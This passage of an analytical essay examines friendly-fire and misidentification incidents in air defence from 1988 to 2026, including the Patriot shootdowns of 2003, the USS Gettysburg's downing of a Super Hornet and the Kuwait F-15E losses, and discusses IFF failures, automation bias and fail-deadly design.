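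The best evidence against blaming the Stark attack is the judgment of David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was about 20 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Carlson was under the same rules and also remembered the Stark, but he judged that the aircraft wasn't a threat, partly because it wasn't transmitting the radar signals of an attacking fighter. Rogers was in a gun battle, and his crew was telling him that the aircraft was diving at him. Even the older rules would probably have let him fire at an F-14 that was actually doing so. The Stark attack made firing a more natural response to an aircraft that didn't answer, but it doesn't explain why the crew got the altitude and identification code wrong.

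### The Tornado and the missile label

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control cabin with a small crew, and several missile launchers, and it can defend against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object it tracks by how the object flies. Depending on the mode, the computer then either recommends an engagement or starts one.

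The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado. On 23 March it was returning to its base in Kuwait after a raid, and its descent took it towards a Patriot battery. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the Patriot crew believed their own radar was under attack.

In 2004, a board of inquiry from Britain's Ministry of Defence reported on why the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in service worldwide, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet them.

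Broad criteria do more damage when there are many friendly aircraft and few real threats. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the campaign, and Iraq isn't known to have fired a single anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery. If one sortie in 10,000 (an invented rate) had produced a matching flight path near a battery, the computer would have labeled about four coalition aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. The crew couldn't have told from the screen that the label was wrong.

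IFF should have caught the error, but the battery's encrypted Mode 4 challenge got no answer. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder had replied at any point during the flight, and thought its power supply had probably failed without warning the crew. The battery could also have sent challenges in an older, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. Those codes wouldn't have helped if the transponder had no power.

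The crew couldn't consult anyone else in the time available. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct voice or data link to battalion headquarters and had to relay messages by radio through another battery. They also couldn't see the wider airspace picture, from which other units might have recognised a returning bomber.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. A person authorised the shot, so formally the battery fired only with human consent. But the battery crew's training had focused on recognising standard threats rather than spotting false alarms, and nothing they had in that minute contradicted the computer. The board thought that the computer would probably have changed its label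 if they had waited, because the Tornado's path was about to change.

Holding fire in this case would have spared the aircraft's crew and given the battery more information, because a missile keeps coming on a consistent track, while an aircraft heading for a runway soon moves in a way a missile wouldn't. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting would have left the battery less time to stop it, or none. The board still criticised rules that let a battery crew fire in self-defence on a computer's label alone, and it recommended reviews of the classification criteria, the firing rules and the transponder's failure warnings.

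### The F-16 and the Hornet

The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot's warning equipment indicated that a radar on the ground had locked on to him. He inferred from this that the radar was hostile and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but hurt nobody.

On 2 April a battery fired at what its system had wrongly labelled a ballistic missile and shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Scharre gives a slightly different account in *Army of None* (2018), in which interference between several Patriot radars may have produced the track of a missile that didn't exist, and White happened to be flying near it.

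In Scharre's account of the launch, the unit's launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. When the missile track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for a decision. The computer was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

If that account is right, this is the most automatic of these shootdowns, and the system was fail-deadly because it remained able to fire until somebody objected. Standby was a safeguard only until someone changed the setting, so an officer who thought he was preparing for a decision had in effect already made it. Each of the two settings presumably made sense on its own, one for preventing accidental launches and the other for meeting missiles that arrive too fast for discussion.

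### What the Defense Science Board found

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its review of Patriot in the war. The board judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot had engaged nine, certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth. The board also named three weaknesses that had contributed to the friendly losses.

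One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). The board wrote that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, and that nobody had fixed it even though exercises had shown this before the war. The public summary gives no failure rate, so outsiders have only the judgment of people who had seen the data.

The second was the lack of shared information. The board found that the links for exchanging tracks between Patriot, radar aircraft and other sensors didn't exist, nor did the means of matching those tracks, although people tended to assume that both were routine. A battery could therefore be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The battery that shot down the Tornado was more isolated than most, but better equipment in its own cabin would only have connected it to a network that didn't work very well.

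The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the missile salvos its designers expected, but the war had nine missile engagements and tens of thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

It argues that with up to 60 Patriot fire units deployed and 41,000 sorties, batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen sometimes. If there were two million observations, for example, and each had a one in a million chance of ending in a mistaken shot, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, which matches the actual number. A test of 10,000 such observations would most probably have found no errors.

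The Army revised its software and training after the shootdowns, but John Hawley, an army psychologist who had studied them, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that rehearsed drills still prepared crews badly for supervising an automated system. Supervisors must notice the rare occasions when the computer is wrong, but drills mostly reward following its recommendations.

### Tower 22 and the Hessen, 2024

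On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. The next day Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two anonymous officials on the preliminary accounts. The officials said an American drone was returning to the base while the enemy drone flew in low, so nobody tried to shoot the enemy drone down.

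The story that the base mistook the drone for a returning friendly one is best treated as an unconfirmed first report, since there is little public detail on the later inquiry. If true, it would be a clear false negative, in which people expected a friendly drone and did not check the identity of the one that arrived. But The Washington Post reported in February 2024 that, according to an early military assessment, the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect, in which case nobody misidentified it. The base also reportedly had equipment for disrupting drones electronically but no weapon for shooting them down, so a correct identification might not have saved the soldiers. Nothing suggests that an automatic system withheld fire.

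About a month later a German frigate made the opposite mistake and fired on an American drone. The Hessen had just joined a European mission to protect shipping in the Red Sea from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, when it detected an MQ-9 Reaper it couldn't identify. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German military news site that said the drone was flying with its transponder off. The Hessen asked nearby allies about the drone and then fired two SM-2 missiles. Both missed, and the Reaper continued its mission.

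As a careful designer would want, the crew used a second check when the first gave no answer. The second check failed too, presumably because the question didn't reach the people flying the drone. Allies' answers are good evidence only if the allies who reply would know about the drone. If several ships that have never heard of it truthfully say it isn't theirs, a crew may count their answers as several confirmations when they are closer to one.

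The available accounts describe a decision by the crew rather than an automatic launch. American officials said they were working with the European Union to investigate and to keep aircraft and ships out of each other's way. The outcome doesn't seem to be public. It is also unclear whether the transponder was completely off or only on standby, which matters because a Mode 5 transponder on standby should still have answered a lethal interrogation.

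### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Navy's investigation of USS Gettysburg gives far more detail than anything else since 2003, though many of its passages are blacked out. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

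The strike group had attacked Houthi targets that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected. The Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two jets "unknown", and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew then identified at least the first of them as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. An airborne early-warning aircraft was also having radar trouble.

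Link 16 and the ship's IFF, which should both have shown the jets as friendly, had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening but was back more than two hours before the shots. The IFF sometimes showed old replies, didn't display Mode 5 replies, or failed to match them with tracks from other sensors. CAPSS (2026), an Indian military research centre, cites the watch officer's logbook, which records an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown, compared with a design figure of zero. This is one of the very few public measurements of IFF in combat.

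Eleven failures a day is about one every two hours. The log, as CAPSS describes it, doesn't show how long the failures lasted or what share of challenges went unanswered, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that a friendly aircraft would appear silent.

The War Zone reports that the people on watch didn't know IFF wasn't working, and a calculation with invented figures shows why that mattered. Suppose that when IFF is working, a friendly aircraft fails to answer one time in twenty and an enemy never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 20. If the ship's equipment is broken half the time, a friendly aircraft appears silent on about 52 per cent of occasions, and silence multiplies the odds by only 1.9. A crew that assumes its IFF works will then treat silence as much stronger evidence of an enemy than it is. The investigators wrote of "expectation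 and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis system, gave an unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* nine months before the Navy published its report. He writes that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile launch, and that the system won't let the crew fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. He had also heard that an operator received a valid answer from the jet before the ship lost track of it and found it again under a new label.

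If Eyer is right about the interlock, it protects friends only when a valid reply gets through. A fault anywhere between the aircraft's transponder and the ship's computer would remove the protection and leave the weapon able to fire. The interlock would therefore be fail-deadly, even though it normally works as a safety device. A fail-safe interlock would block the shot unless the crew had positive evidence that the target was an enemy, or at least whenever the IFF equipment reported a fault. With IFF failing eleven times a day, it would sometimes stop the ship from defending itself during a missile attack.

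The captain decided to fire. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew, and criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The captain had lost track of what was happening, and his team couldn't help him work it out.

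The admiral's staff on the carrier could also have overruled the cruiser, but did not do so in time. At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

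A veto works only if someone recognises the mistake and tells the person firing before the missile launches. In this case, several people had part of the information, but none of them got it to the captain in time. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes this to a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and too little joint training and cohesion. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it took no part in planning that evening's raid.

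The Navy replaced the captain a few weeks later. It has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF software fault also affected other warships. The public version of the report omits many of the conclusions, and officials won't say who else they disciplined.

The Navy's emphasis on the captain's judgment is fair, since he had evidence against firing. But dozens of ships had equipment that could make friendly forces appear not to respond to IFF, and some of their captains would eventually have faced the same choice. Retraining captains helps only if their ships also clearly show when IFF has stopped working.

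### Kuwait, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Less than a day later, on the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all ejected safely. At first, the two events look like repeats of the Stark and Vincennes incidents.

The defences in Kuwait failed to detect the drone that killed six soldiers. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) describes an Army investigation that became public on 2 December. Radar didn't pick up the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The inquiry concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and didn't blame anyone. A survivor has asked Congress for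 an independent investigation. Any default the defences had for unidentified drones never applied, because nobody knew the drone was there.

The cause of the F-15E losses has not been settled. The main official account is still CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued on the day of the losses. It attributes them to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and says more information will follow once investigators have established the cause.

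Press reports suggest that a pilot, rather than a missile battery, shot down the three F-15Es. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, wrote that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. The War Zone could not independently confirm this (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). Sources gave Air & Space Forces Magazine a similar account, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also held a Kuwaiti jet responsible, and CENTCOM declined to comment. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that by September the Congressional Research Service was listing all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses,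 though the listing does not explain how the friendly fire happened.

Nobody has published what the Kuwaiti pilot saw, or whether he sent an IFF challenge. It isn't clear whether the American transponders were on. A former fighter pilot quoted in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* thought that a silent transponder would not have justified the attack, because an aircraft has to show some hostile intent. He also found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. The Kuwaiti pilot reportedly made three separate launches at three jets, which makes an accidental launch seem unlikely but is consistent with a single mistaken belief about the whole formation.

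New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* draws a lesson about automated weapons from the incident. If the press reports are correct, a person in a cockpit fired the missiles, and no public evidence shows that software chose the targets. So these losses don't yet support the lesson, though it may be right about other weapons.

The deaths at Port Shuaiba may have made the Kuwaitis quicker to fire, and NDTV describes Kuwaiti forces as on edge that morning, but the only evidence of a link is the timing. The deaths and the Kuwaiti fire also involved different countries' forces. People have supposed a similar link between the Stark and the Vincennes, but in that case the Navy publicly rewrote its rules after the Stark. No change in Kuwaiti or American procedures since the Kuwaiti incident appears to be public.

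### The failed confirmations

| Case | Confirmation that failed | Who or what decided | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | The crew assumed that a known Iraqi jet was harmless and challenged it too late | Crew; the automatic gun was on standby | False negative, 37 killed |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A military code credited to the wrong aircraft; unanswered radio warnings | Captain, relying on his crew's reports | False positive, 290 killed |
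| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No IFF answer; a computer's missile label that nobody could check | Crew, relying on the label | False positive, 2 killed |
| F-16 and Patriot, 2003 | A radar warning taken as proof of an enemy | Pilot | False positive, radar damaged |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A false ballistic missile track | Reportedly the computer, once an officer had readied the launchers | False positive, 1 killed |
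| Tower 22, 2024 | Disputed: mistaken for a friend, or never detected | No attempt to shoot it down | False negative, 3 killed |
| Hessen, 2024 | Transponder reportedly off; allies couldn't identify the drone | Crew | False positive, both missiles missed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable IFF and Link 16 that the crew thought were working | Captain | False positive, 1 jet lost |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | No detection, so nothing to confirm | Nobody | False negative, 6 killed |
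| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | False positive, 3 jets lost |

The table has seven false positives and three false negatives, but these counts don't show that weapons and crews shoot at friends more often than they fail to recognize enemies, because armed forces investigate cases in which somebody dies or an expensive aircraft is lost. There is no inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire on a silent friend. If a crew wrongly ignores an attacker who then misses, it may never learn of its mistake.

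Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 depends heavily on the denominator. Its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of those 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000. A designer choosing what a weapon should do when it cannot confirm an identity needs to know how often crews fired when a friendly aircraft failed to answer an identification query, but nobody has published how many failed to answer.

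The record includes two correct decisions to hold fire. Carlson let the airliner fly on, and the Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet without firing at it. The first is known only because another ship's missile hit the airliner, and the second only because an earlier missile from the Gettysburg had hit a friendly aircraft.
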